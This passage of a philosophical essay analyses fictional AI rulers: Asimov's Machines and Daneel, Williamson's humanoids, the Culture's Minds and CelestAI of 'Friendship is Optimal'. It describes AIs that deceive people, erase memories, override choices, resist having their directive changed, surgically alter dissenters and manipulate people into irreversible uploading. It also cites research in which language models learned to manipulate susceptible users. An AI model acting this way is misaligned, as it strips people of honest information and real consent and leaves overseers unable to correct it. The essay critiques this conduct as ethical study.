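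Golan Trevize, a traveller looking for the lost Earth, finds Daneel on the Moon at the end of *Foundation and Earth* (1986). Trevize asks how a robot can tell what harms humanity, and Daneel admits that he and Giskard "could never decide". A robot can see whether a person is hurt, but humanity is an abstraction. Daneel also says he seldom managed to prevent the disasters of galactic history. Joining everyone into a single mind attracts him partly because it would give him something definite to protect.

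Calvin assumed the Machines knew what was good for humanity, even if nobody else did. Daneel shares their aim of serving humanity's good and has far more experience, but he doesn't know what that good is. For thousands of years he has hidden his work from anyone who might have told him he was getting it wrong. When the Laws stop him from making the final choice about the galaxy, he arranges for Trevize to make it, so one man decides for trillions who have never heard of the plan.

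### Three things a ruler may hide

A ruler can hide that it rules, how it rules or what it is doing now. Suppose a woman owns a chain of bakeries. She might pretend to have retired while her son passes off her instructions as his own. Her staff might know that she runs the chain, but not that she pays a cashier to report what the others say. Or they might know that she runs it and how she makes her decisions, but not that she is thinking of closing a shop.

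| Ruler | Do people know that it rules? | Do they know how? | Do they know what it is doing now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Machines | No, people think they only advise | No | No |
| Daneel Olivaw | No | No | No |
| A Culture Hub | Yes | Mostly | Usually, if they ask |
| Special Circumstances | Yes, as a branch of Contact | In outline | No |

Everyone on Asimov's Earth has heard of the Machines, but people don't know that these advisers have taken over. In the Culture, everyone knows that machines rule. Residents talk to their Hub every day, and even Horza, who fought for the Culture's enemies, knew that machines ran the Culture. Citizens have also heard of Special Circumstances, but they don't know everything it does, because it plots in secret. Gurgeh never suspected it of blackmailing him, which suggests that people think it uses its worst methods only on foreigners.

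Temporary secrecy about a particular plan is the easiest kind to justify. Drivers can agree that the police should use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that citizens should be able to debate in public which kinds of secret their government may keep. The Culture could hold such a debate about Special Circumstances, and it did admit its part in the Chelgrian civil war afterwards. Asimov's humans couldn't hold one about the Machines without learning that the Machines ruled them.

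Hiding the ruler requires further deceptions. Villafranca had noticed something true, so his colleagues had to keep thinking he was making excuses. Giskard erased memories, and Daneel's robots removed every mention of Earth from the archives of other planets.

### Tests of publicity

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he wrote, if the rule behind it could not be made public. A ruler who planned to break treaties whenever it suited him couldn't announce the plan, because nobody would sign a treaty with him. Kant thought that if everyone would resist a policy as soon as they heard of it, the reason must be that it threatens everyone with injustice.

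The Machines' policy towards their critics seems to work only in secret. If they announced that they would give misleading figures to anyone who organised against them, engineers would check every answer and the Society would gain members. The plot in *Excession* also depends on secrecy, since nobody could ask citizens to vote for a plan to trick them into a war.

The test needs some care, though, because people who hid Jews from the Nazis couldn't announce it, and they weren't acting unjustly. We should ask whether the people who would resist have a fair complaint. Some of the Society's members are ambitious men who mainly resent taking orders, and the Machines could argue that such men would bring back war. That risk might justify stopping them, but it is harder to see how it justifies letting Villafranca believe that he had caused a cave-in.

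Kant also warned that a policy can pass the test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his intentions. The Culture's Minds may rule openly because they have nothing to be ashamed of, or because nobody could stop them. Few readers would want to live under Williamson's humanoids, even though they openly state their motto.

John Rawls used publicity to judge whole societies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described a well-ordered society as one in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice, knows the others accept them, and has good reason to think the main institutions follow them. He later added that people should also be able to learn the reasoning behind those principles, so that their support doesn't depend on illusions. On Asimov's Earth, people support the system because of an illusion, the belief that they are taking good advice.

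The Culture does much better, but even if a Hub published all its reasons, its residents wouldn't understand most of them. This may not be a serious failing. Patients don't understand the chemistry of an anaesthetic either, but they can find out how often people wake up from it. The Culture's statistics on its interventions could serve the same purpose if someone other than Contact can check them.

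Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that some acts might be right only if nobody heard of them, and added that this opinion should also be kept fairly secret. Bernard Williams objected to this secrecy and called the view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. He had in mind an elite that works out what is best while the people under it live by simpler rules, which the elite encourages but doesn't believe.

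The Machines fit this description well. People trust them because the First Law forbids a robot to harm any human being, so Villafranca had good reason to think that no Machine would give him an answer that would ruin him. But if Calvin is right, the Machines follow a different rule, which lets them harm a few people for the sake of the rest.

In "Secrecy in Consequentialism" (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that it can be right to do something in secret if it does the most good only when nobody knows about it. A common reply is that human elites are often wrong and their secrets come out. That reply doesn't work against Asimov's Machines, which apparently don't make mistakes and can't be caught. Anyone who still thinks the Machines wrong Villafranca must object to the deception itself.

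### What use is the truth to the powerless?

People who can't change their rulers may still be able to persuade them. A Hub may take notice when residents criticise it, because the Minds care what others think of them. Villafranca did object, but he was blaming a Machine that everyone regarded as a tool. Ngoma explained the complaint by saying "he wasn't going to blame himself, was he?"

People who knew that machines ruled them could also make better plans. Calvin suggests that humanity might be happiest with fewer people and no industry, in which case the Machines would lead it there, preferably without telling anyone. A student planning to spend ten years learning to build power stations would want to know that. People also can't decide to leave a ruler they don't know about, though on Asimov's Earth they would have had nowhere to go.

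The truth would also let people decide what they approve of. Someone who thanks Byerley's government for the peace is thanking the wrong rulers, and she might be less grateful if she knew how the Machines kept it. Ngoma is proud of his new capital city, which he thinks proves that people haven't lost their initiative. He might be just as proud if he knew the truth, but without it he can't tell how much of the achievement is human.

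Trevize learns something like this about himself. Two women helped him on his journey, and Daneel admits that he influenced both to look kindly on Trevize. "I ought to have known it wasn't I," says Trevize, half sadly. Daneel answers that both women liked him from the start, and that he only strengthened the feeling. This hurts Trevize's vanity a little, but he now knows which part of his success was his own.

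### Would the truth only make them unhappy?

Calvin justifies the secrecy by saying that the truth would hurt people's pride, and the Machines must not make people unhappy. A welfarist could accept this as a good reason. If the news would distress billions of people and help none of them, it would be hard to say why they should hear it.

Doctors used to argue in much the same way. When the psychiatrist Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about nine in ten preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, mostly because they feared it would destroy hope. In a similar survey published in 1979, nearly all preferred to tell them. By then treatment had improved, but doctors had also come to accept that most patients wanted to know. The doctors of 1961 thought they were sparing patients' feelings, but they had not found out what those patients wanted. A doctor can ask a patient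 how much she wants to know, which respects the few who would rather not know.

The Culture is the best evidence in fiction that people can know machines run their society and be happy. Its citizens grew up with the idea, which makes it easier to accept, though Gurgeh's complaint that the individual is obsolete shows that it still bothers some of them. Adults who learned overnight that their governments were only for show would probably take it worse, which may be a reason to tell them gradually.

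Apart from the wish to spare people's feelings, Calvin also defends secrecy on the grounds that people would fight a planned change if the Machines told them about it. A bad ruler could use the same reason as a good one, and people who aren't told the plans can't tell which they have.

She doesn't keep the secret herself, either. Five years after her talk with Byerley, she tells the whole story to a reporter, who publishes it after her death.

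## Robots that protect people from every risk

Asimov's Machines hide their rule because people would fight it. The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) operate openly, with a shop that displays their motto in the window. They have little reason to hide because nobody has yet managed to stop them.

### What happens in Two Rivers

Underhill sells household androids, clumsy machines that will lay a table if someone gives the order slowly and in the right pitch. Walking home one day, he finds a gleaming new building on a previously vacant block. Inside, a small black humanoid greets him by name and offers his family a free trial. A single brain called the Central, on the distant planet Wing IV, controls every humanoid. The humanoids' motto is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The Central runs on the same rule, which the humanoids call the Prime Directive.

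At first the humanoids hardly need force. In the opening that Astounding printed, one asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its service. When he refuses, it tells him he has no real choice, because human enterprise is no longer necessary. One of his salesmen resigns after getting a humanoid, which says he needn't work any more. The bank calls in Underhill's loans. His wife, Aurora, accepts the free trial, and by evening the machine has delighted her by cleaning the house, doing her hair and giving their daughter Gay a music lesson.

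The humanoids then begin to ban anything risky. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid helping the police tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings. In the full text, which Moskowitz (1966) reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*, the humanoids rebuild his house with doors, windows and bath taps that only they can work, since somebody might jump or drown himself. They clear out his workshop and take away the darts and the archery set. When he sarcastically asks for wooden blocks, they tell him that wood is hard and has splinters, but that he may have plastic ones.

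The humanoids bar Aurora from her kitchen because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. They also take away her needlework, her car, and her novels, because the novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. When they take away her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life, she cries. Her son Frank has to give up his football, skates and pocketknife. He runs away, and a humanoid brings him back to school. Gay may keep her violin, but she stops playing because she will never be as good as her new teachers. On other planets the humanoids have also banned laboratories and most active sports, rationed alcohol and supervised sex.

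Aurora's lodger, an ill old man called Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. After one of his discoveries led to a war that ruined his planet, he lost faith in people and built the machines to save them from themselves. He was pleased with the result until a stranger crossed a range of burning mountains to kill him. The humanoids overpowered the man and operated on his brain, and he woke up grinning and whispering that he liked them.

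Sledge then toured the planet and found people sitting idle, "pampered prisoners" with nothing worth doing. He tried to alter the directive, but the humanoids dragged him away from the Central and exiled him. He tried three times to go back and destroy the Central.

Sledge had given himself an exemption, so the humanoids may not enter the place where he lives, touch him or interfere with him unless he asks. In his rooms over the garage, he and Underhill build a device to set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV, more than a hundred light-years away. It fails because the humanoids had known about it all along and had shielded the Central, using a method they learned from the man who came to kill Sledge. They let him finish the device because they wanted it as a source of power.

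Sledge collapses, and the humanoid beside him doesn't move, because the exemption forbids it to help. Sledge whispers that he gives up the exemption. The next day he sits in a hospital bed with a bandaged head, cheerful and rather blank. A humanoid explains that it removed a tumour, which had made him imagine that he invented the humanoids and disliked the directive. On the way home Underhill, terrified, tells the humanoid driving him that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation.

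### The sequel and its ending

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, wanted a sequel, so Williamson wrote *The Humanoids* (1949). It is set about ninety years later and follows a physicist, Clay Forester. The humanoids give his bored wife a drug that makes her contented but wipes out most of her mind. Forester joins a group of rebels with psychic powers, but they fail to reach the Central. The humanoids then treat him against his will, and he wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist. The rebels' leader now admires the humanoids as much as he does.

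Kirkus Reviews found the novel "more hopeful" than the story. Williamson later said he had meant the ending as a tragedy, told from the point of view of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy, but that no two of the perhaps fifty newspaper reviews he had seen read it the same way. In 1983 he told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, that the short story had made the same point more effectively, though he didn't think ambiguity was really a bad thing.

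Forester's own judgment can't settle whether he is better off, because the humanoids have changed the mind he would judge with. Their treatment was supposed to make him content, so his contentment at the end shows only that it worked. Readers who find the ending hopeful need other reasons from the book.

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery 1991), Williamson said he wrote the story just after the war, when the atomic bomb had made people fear what well-meant inventions might do. In his notes, he gave the theme as the idea that a perfect machine would be "perfectly destructive". He told Tibbetts that the humanoids were also a metaphor for a mechanised society that leaves individuals less and less freedom.

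Jack Williamson saw his own childhood in "With Folded Hands" only when he looked back much later. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother was so frightened of the place that she kept him in a crib for too long. He felt over-protected by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". This may be why the humanoids are so gentle, and why Aurora cries when she can't get rid of them.

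### Paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. A crib restricts a baby in this way, and nobody thinks the baby has a right to crawl into danger. Treating an adult the same way is harder to justify.

Some of what the humanoids do isn't paternalism. Underhill endangered other people when he ignored the stop light, and a human policeman would have stopped him too. Ruining his business was hard on him, but the humanoids didn't do it to protect him from androids. Taking away Aurora's sweets is paternalism, since nobody else was at risk.

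John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force him to do anything. But he thought a passer-by may pull back a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, which protects people whose choices aren't really their own because they are mistaken, confused or very young. Hard paternalism overrides people who know what they are doing. Aurora knows that stoves are hot and sweets are fattening, so the humanoids' treatment of her is hard paternalism.

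Interfering with what people do also differs from interfering with what they want. Suppose an eighty-year-old man insists on clearing his own gutters. His daughter could hide the ladder, which would make him furious, or slip him a drug that removed his interest in gutters, which would leave him happy indoors. Most people would think the drug much worse, even though it would cause him less distress.

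One reason is that the man without a ladder can still object. He can borrow a neighbour's ladder or persuade his daughter that she has misjudged the danger. The drug removes his objection along with his wish, so she will never find out if she was wrong. Someone who counts only how people feel has trouble explaining what is wrong with this, and would have to call Sledge's operation a success. But changing a person's wants isn't always an injury, because some people ask for the change, as a smoker does by taking a pill to stop the craving. Sledge did not ask for his operation.

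In Williamson's story, the humanoids' bans on activities such as football make people miserable. Because the humanoids want everyone to be happy, they operate on people to change their desires rather than lift the bans.

### Where the humanoids go wrong

The Prime Directive mentions harm but not choice. The humanoids care about happiness, and constantly say so, but they treat it as something to produce in people. Telling them to increase choice as well might not help, because they could do that by offering Underhill plastic blocks in ten thousand colours. A person's choices would have to limit what the humanoids may do to him, even when overriding his choices would make him safer. Sledge's exemption was a limit of this kind, and his rooms are the only place in Two Rivers where anyone can still use a lathe.

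Sledge's exemption was dangerous, since the humanoid would have let him die on the floor. But when Underhill asked it to fetch a doctor, it agreed at once. If everybody in Two Rivers had been given the same exemption, the town would have been more dangerous than it was under the humanoids but a far better place to live, though Underhill would probably still have lost his business.

The motto requires the humanoids to obey as well as to guard, without ranking the two duties. They obey small orders promptly, but when Aurora wants to be rid of them, one replies that its function is "to serve all men, forever". Because they serve humanity in general, no individual can dismiss them. Asimov's Laws explicitly rank protection above obedience, and Williamson shows what such a ranking would do to one household when the machines see danger in everything.

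Nobody can amend the directive, either. Sledge had a good reason for locking it, because politicians and adventurers on his planet had wanted unrestricted machines for new wars. But the lock also prevents him from changing it himself. The humanoids even treat the wish to change the directive as proof that a person isn't fit to change it. One tells Underhill that his attempt to break the directive has proved he can't tell good from evil.

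This last fault seems the worst, since it makes the others permanent. Sledge would have corrected the directive after his tour of the planet if he could have reached the relays. But it would not have been safe to give him alone the power to change it, given what he built when he was bitter. A vote might have been safer, but a single vote at the start would have done little good, because Aurora would surely have voted for the humanoids in the first week.

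### What writers on AI have made of the story

Computer scientists took an interest in the humanoids long before anyone spoke of AI alignment. The novelist Frederik Pohl, who often wrote with Williamson, reported in 1978 that Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, considered *The Humanoids* the best non-technical description of how real artificial intelligence was likely to work. A biographical note in Williamson's *The Humanoid Touch* (1980) claimed that MIT still taught the novel to graduate students. Such notes are promotional, but Minsky's opinion makes the claim believable.

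Later work on alignment discusses the same faults under other names. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), describes "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves its goal in a way its makers would have rejected. In one example, a machine told to make people happy puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. It may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its makers meant. Similarly, Sledge never meant the humanoids to apply their directive so thoroughly, yet they drag him away when he tries to correct it.

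Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), proposes building machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from how they behave. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, because it would treat the attempt as evidence that it had made a mistake. It would also have treated Aurora's tears as evidence of what she wanted. The AI researcher Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that a machine with a mistaken model of human wishes might still ignore the switch. A humanoid that had come to regard unhappiness as a symptom of brain tumours would have a mistaken model of this kind.

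### Prime Intellect, the Culture and the Golden Age

Other fictional machines protect people less strictly. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002), a computer that obeys Asimov's Laws gains almost unlimited control over matter and forbids only dying. Caroline, who was old and dying when it took over, becomes famous for a sport in which people are killed in elaborate ways. The players can make the computer promise not to rescue them early, but it always restores them afterwards.

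Caroline's sport would have appalled the humanoids, yet she hates Prime Intellect as much as Underhill hates them. A single ban can matter a great deal if it covers the thing a person most wants to decide for herself. She and the computer's designer eventually bring about its collapse, and are apparently left alone on a wild Earth. Caroline has done to everyone else what Prime Intellect did to her, since billions of people who may have liked living for ever had no say.

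The Culture lets people risk death. In *Look to Windward*, people on Masaq' Orbital go rafting on rivers of lava, and some are killed. Many citizens let the machines keep a copy of their minds, from which a Hub can restore them in a new body, but anyone may refuse, and a person without a copy who dies in the lava cannot be restored. Fal 'Ngeestra, a gifted guesser in *Consider Phlebas*, breaks a leg while climbing. A Hub protects its residents by default, for example by using drones to catch people who fall off cliffs, but they can refuse this protection. Most residents eventually choose to die anyway.

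In John C. Wright's *The Golden Age* (2002) and its two sequels, the machines go further. The Sophotechs, superintelligences that advise people in the far future, won't stop anyone from wrecking their own life, because they think people have the right to do so. The wife of the hero, Phaethon, has retreated into a permanent dream, and the law forbids him to wake her. When Phaethon offends respectable opinion, nearly everyone refuses to deal with him, and he ends up among other outcasts who waste their lives on drugs and artificial dreams. The Sophotechs could easily rescue these people but choose not to.

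The humanoids care about harm and ignore choice, while the Sophotechs come close to the reverse. The Culture's machines leave people free to take risks and also look after them when things go wrong, so a citizen who ruins himself still has a home, food and medical care. Wright's novels treat such generosity as a threat to freedom, but it is hard to see what freedom the outcasts would lose if someone offered them a doctor they could refuse.

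### Power or tolerance?

The Culture's lava rafters escape paternalism, but it isn't obvious what protects their freedom to raft. If the Hub of Masaq' Orbital decided that rafting caused too much grief, the residents could call a vote and insist that it continue. The cable cars suggest that this might work, at least if the Hub was willing to accept the result. But the Hub could easily keep the rafts out of the lava, and no human could stop it. In practice the rafters seem to depend on the Minds' tolerance, and it is a further question whether people can be content with a freedom that their ruler could take back.

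But giving voters more power wouldn't necessarily help the rafters. Real democracies make people wear seat belts and ban many drugs, and a majority on Masaq' might vote to close the lava rivers. A rafter needs whoever is in charge to respect her own refusal of protection. Sledge is the only person in Williamson's story whose refusal counts, though by then he is no longer a ruler and is living, sick, in a rented room.

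Even in the Culture, a person's refusal counts only if a Mind accepts that they are sane, as the ship *Arbitrary* did with Linter. The ship's test was close to the one Mill set for the man at the bridge. The humanoids also tested for sanity, and Sledge failed because he disliked their directive.

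## Consent obtained by a superior persuader

In Williamson's story, only the humanoids' inventor can refuse their care, whereas everyone in Iceman's "Friendship is Optimal" can refuse to be uploaded. The AI that comes to run the world may not upload anybody without that person's agreement. It keeps to this rule throughout and still uploads nearly the whole human race.

### How the world empties

Hanna runs the games company Hofvarpnir Studios and is one of the world's leading experts on AI. The company shut down the AI she wrote for an earlier game because it showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and she fears that somebody else will soon build a worse one. When the toymaker Hasbro commissions a *My Little Pony* game, she takes the chance to build a safe AI first. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, she gives it one drive, to satisfy human values through friendship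 and ponies. Players know it as Princess Celestia, the ruler of Equestria in the cartoon, and readers usually call it CelestAI.

CelestAI needs a person's spoken or written agreement before it uploads her or alters her mind, and it may not coerce anyone. Both limits are weaker than they sound, because coercion means only what the AI's programmed definition covers, and the right words count as agreement even if the speaker is drunk or has no idea what she is agreeing to. CelestAI may also keep asking for as long as a person lives. According to TV Tropes, a yes blurted out in anger is enough.

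Uploading destroys the old body. Many of the first people to choose it are dying anyway, but David is a lonely college student who isn't. In the game he has befriended Butterscotch, a shy unicorn, after standing up for her against a bully. CelestAI tells him that most attractive women at college chase a minority of arrogant men, and that he is unhappy because he has only lately realised it. The story doesn't say whether this is true, but it persuades David to upload, and he becomes a unicorn called Light Sparks. Butterscotch, until then only a character in a game, becomes a conscious being, and CelestAI rewrites her past to remove the constant bullying.

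Rachel, a young girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to an upload centre and becomes a winged foal called Almond Tart.

Lars, a colleague of Hanna's, thinks ponies are for girls. He dislikes the deal that allows uploading, but he backs it because it will make him rich and he can take the credit. The deal then ruins him in a way he hadn't expected, as his money buys less and less of what he enjoys. People in dull but necessary jobs are among those who upload, so life gets worse for everyone else, which gives more people a reason to go. An angry restaurant owner smashes a statue at a centre with a frying pan and threatens Lars with the pan.

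CelestAI gets him to a centre and serves him a virtual beer, apparently while injecting a lot of real alcohol into his blood. He agrees to upload, becomes Hoppy Times and has a miserable first month. Then he learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed being a pony. He asks for the alteration and demands to know why CelestAI didn't arrange for him to want it in the first place, then realises, as it stares at him, that it did.

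CelestAI also protects itself from rivals. It deletes Hanna's research from the internet, persuades programmers to upload if they could build another AI, and destroys the AIs that others have already made. One of these was about to release a plague that would have fixed every human face in a grin. Hanna uploads too, and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister.

After a few decades only one man remains, and he dies without agreeing to upload. CelestAI then takes the Earth apart to make more computers, killing everything still alive on it, and goes on to the rest of the Milky Way and other galaxies. It destroys intelligent species that fall outside its definition of a human. One six-limbed species happens to fit the definition, so CelestAI persuades its members to upload.

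### What makes consent valid

*Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, describes the usual conditions for consent in medicine. The doctor must tell the patient what matters about the treatment, which is called disclosure. The patient must be capable of making the decision and must understand what she is told. Her choice must also be voluntary, so nobody may force or manipulate her into it.

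Some philosophers add that a person who consents needs an acceptable alternative. Serena Olsaretti defended this in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) with two imaginary cities. Daisy may leave hers whenever she likes, but it lies in the middle of a desert that would kill her. Wendy's city has an electric fence around it, but she has everything she wants there and would stay anyway. Olsaretti concludes that Wendy stays voluntarily and Daisy doesn't, even though only Daisy is free to leave.

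A woman with a tumour may have no acceptable alternative to an operation, but we still think her consent to it is good, because the surgeon didn't give her the tumour. If a man poisoned her and then sold her the antidote, he could hardly defend himself by pointing out that she agreed to buy it. The dying people who upload first are like the woman with the tumour, and if they know what uploading involves, there is little wrong with their consent.

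Lars is more like the woman who was sold the antidote. His old life had lost its appeal largely because CelestAI was emptying the world, though he had helped it do so. He was too drunk to understand the decision or make it freely. CelestAI also hid from him that it could alter his mind to suit his new body, and he would have refused if he had known. His consent fails every condition, and a court would not uphold even an ordinary sale on the same evidence.

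David's case is harder. He is sober, he seems to know roughly what uploading is, and the world outside hasn't yet fallen apart. What CelestAI says to him about women exploits a weakness, so it is manipulation. But CelestAI also offers him good reasons for going, such as company and interesting problems to work on. If he would have gone for those reasons alone, the remark about women made no difference, and his consent seems good enough. CelestAI presumably knows whether he would have, but David doesn't know and can't find out.

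Rachel is too young to consent to anything irreversible, and the only alternative she can see is going back to her mother. Her decision may still be the easiest of the three to defend, because adults rightly rescue abused children without waiting for their permission. But this justifies only taking her away from her mother. An AI that can manage Hasbro could have found her a foster home and asked her again at eighteen whether she wanted to become a pony.

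### A persuader that knows the answer

A person can consent even when the other party knows in advance what the answer will be. A woman who proposes to her boyfriend may be certain he will say yes, but his yes still counts, because her certainty rests only on his wish to marry her. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, suggest that an AI might pre-empt people's agency just by predicting their choices accurately enough, and mention 30 percent accuracy as a possible threshold. That seems too low, since many waiters could predict a regular customer's order more accurately.

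Consent becomes doubtful when the answer depends on how somebody asks, and the asker knows which way of asking gets which answer. Suppose a woman would agree to upload on the evening after a quarrel with her sister, but would refuse on almost any other day. An ordinary salesman might happen to call that evening, whereas CelestAI can wait for it or arrange the quarrel. It can also choose how to speak to her. In a comment on a follow-up by Chatoyance, Iceman accepted the criticism that his CelestAI had spoken to everyone in much the same way, when it would obviously have adapted to each listener.

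A yes normally tells us something about what a person wants. Suppose half the people in a town are willing to upload, meaning they would choose it if they thought it over calmly. A clerk asks everybody once. Nine in ten of the willing people say yes, and so do one in ten of the unwilling, who are tired or want to please him. Someone who said yes to the clerk is therefore 90 percent likely to be willing. CelestAI then asks everybody at the moment it judges best, and gets a yes from 99 percent of the willing and 98 percent of the unwilling. Someone who said yes to CelestAI is only about 50 percent likely to be willing, roughly the same as before anyone was asked. The agreement is as real as the one given to the clerk, but it tells us almost nothing about whether the person would choose uploading after thinking it over calmly.

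Even a much worse persuader would eventually succeed under Hanna's rules. A man might dislike the idea but have one bad day in a thousand on which he would say yes. If CelestAI asks him every day for ten years, the chance that it asks on at least one of those days is about 97 percent. His thousands of refusals don't protect him, because only a yes is irreversible.

Laws on irreversible choices usually take the opposite approach. Under Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, a dying person who wants a prescription to end his life normally must ask aloud twice, at least fifteen days apart, and once in writing, and he can change his mind at any time. Hanna could have given CelestAI a similar rule. It would have helped the man with the bad days a good deal, but the woman in November much less, because CelestAI could have arranged a second quarrel.

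A better test is whether someone would say yes on most days and to most honest phrasings of the question. CelestAI could apply this test far more accurately than any doctor and upload only the people who pass. But Hanna only told it to get people to say yes, so it has no reason to apply the test. Even if an AI did apply it, nobody else could check its judgment of what a person would have said on the days it didn't ask.

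### When the values move

CelestAI's defenders can say that none of this matters much if people end up with what they value, as Lars seems to. After CelestAI alters him, he spends his time drinking and having sex in a private world that it has stocked with about a hundred females to every male. But he enjoys being a pony only because CelestAI changed what he enjoys, so his satisfaction proves no more than Forester's did after the humanoids treated him. Hanna wants very much not to have made a terrible mistake when she built CelestAI. TV Tropes points out that CelestAI can satisfy that wish too, presumably by making sure she never believes she made one.

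Mitelut and colleagues describe the general problem with a diagram. In the usual picture of a safe AI, people's intentions determine what the AI should do, and nothing in the picture determines the intentions. Their diagram adds arrows from the AI back to the person. Let S(v, o) be how well an outcome o satisfies someone with values v. Most people who ask an AI to satisfy them assume that it will look for a better o. An AI that aims only to increase S can look for a more convenient v instead, which may be much easier. They propose penalising the AI separately for any loss of human agency, meaning people's power to control their present and future goals. The AI would then aim to maximise S minus the penalty.

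They also tested the idea with simulated people who learned from experience which options they liked, while an AI that never lied or coerced them recommended what to do. Preferences that arose by chance tended to grow stronger. Suppose a man likes chess and gardening equally, but wins two good games of chess in his first week. An adviser that goes by what he seems to enjoy recommends more chess, he improves, and ten years later he no longer thinks of gardening. In the simulations, the AI could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten or a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. Real people are much more complicated than these learners, so the numbers may not mean much, but the same process could occur without the AI having any bad intentions.

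Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to judge how much agency people have lost, because humans can't foresee what such systems will do. Lars would then have to rely on CelestAI's own judgment of what it had done to him. Their other suggestion, a fixed limit on how far an AI may influence anybody's values, looks safer because people could set it beforehand. CelestAI got around Hanna's fixed limits, but she had defined them badly.

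In "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues asked which values an AI should serve when a person's values can change. If it serves the values she started with, it may hold her to opinions she has sensibly outgrown. If it serves the values she ends up with, it can choose them for her. Lars would have refused the alteration beforehand, but now he would be furious if anyone reversed it. A rule against all influence would also forbid teaching. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an aligned AI should do, and each either permitted influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious to help much.

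Iceman has since come to doubt his own premise. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he argued that no existing AI system resembles CelestAI, because none takes a goal such as friendship and ponies and pursues it to conclusions its makers would reject. In *Varieties of Doom*, John David Pressman, who writes about AI, reports that Iceman also thinks language models learn human values from text. Pressman calls the retraction premature.

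An AI can learn whom it can manipulate without having a goal like CelestAI's. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win the approval of simulated users, as a company might train a chatbot on its customers' ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the users would fall for manipulative answers, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users might have noticed the manipulation. Still, the models did a crude version of what CelestAI does to David.

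### Heaven or horror?

Iceman wrote "Friendship is Optimal" partly as a warning about AI, but many readers wanted to live in the world it describes. In *MLP*, a long review of the *My Little Pony* cartoon, the essayist Gwern Branwen recalls that the story split readers evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia, though this is an impression and not a count. Branwen's example of a common response is a reader who expected Equestria to be hell and still preferred it to the real world. According to TV Tropes, other fans had to explain to some readers that the story was supposed to be horror. Pressman thinks its main effect, whatever the intent, is to make people long for "pony heaven".

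The admirers' best argument is that the alternatives were worse. Hanna seems to have foreseen most of what CelestAI would do, and to have preferred it to the AI that somebody else would have built. Eldraeverse's post *Friendship is Optimal* (2016) partly agrees. The writer, who has a fictional universe of his own, sees cosmic horror in the story and wants tighter rules on consent, but thinks people who blunder into making a god and survive in recognisable form have been "absurdly" lucky.

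Admirers can also say that parents, advertisers and accidents of birth already shape everyone's values without consent, and rarely with as much concern for our happiness as CelestAI has. Almost nobody in Equestria gets bored, even over hundreds of millions of years, and people who want to die may do so if CelestAI agrees that death would satisfy their values.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that influence is always wrong. But parents and advertisers push people toward different views, and a child raised with one set of opinions can meet someone who holds others. An uploaded person mostly meets ponies that CelestAI has designed for her, so anyone who might talk her out of something is there because CelestAI thinks their presence would satisfy her. The lack of boredom isn't much of a recommendation either, since CelestAI removes boredom on request.

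Readers who see a horror story usually point to the species that CelestAI destroys. An admirer may be right that an AI with a broader definition of "human" would have spared them, but that doesn't help Butterscotch. CelestAI values the ponies it makes as much as uploaded humans, and Pressman calls them full people who exist solely to be the perfect supporting cast for somebody else's life. They are happy with this because CelestAI made them that way. Nobody agrees to be born, but parents don't usually design a daughter to fall in love with a particular person, as CelestAI designed Butterscotch to do.

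Other writers have continued the story with Iceman's permission. In Chatoyance's "Caelum est Conterrens" (roughly "Heaven is terrifying"), Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves the game, has to decide whether she can understand what uploading means and whether she can trust CelestAI's account of it. Early readers disagreed even about the opening chapters. One found it disturbing that the game pronounced Síofra's name correctly at the first attempt, and another replied that games are supposed to work. A reader called the moment when CelestAI tells her to go to bed "priceless". A third wrote "So manipulative and not." At this stage a considerate friend and a very good salesman would behave the same way, and Síofra cannot tell which she is dealing with.

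Defoloce's "Always Say No" follows Greg, a former American soldier living in what remains of the United States after most people have gone. He doesn't want to upload, and under Hanna's rules CelestAI can't force him to. According to TV Tropes, it enlists him to reach other people who have decided they want to upload.

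## Whether a kind ruler still wrongs the people it rules

Lars has grounds for complaint against CelestAI, even though it removed his wish to complain. Most people on a Culture Orbital can't point to any such grounds. As far as they know, their Hub has never lied to them or altered their minds, and it lets them take risks such as rafting on lava. If the Hub still wrongs them, it must be because of what it has the power to do to them.

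### The kind master

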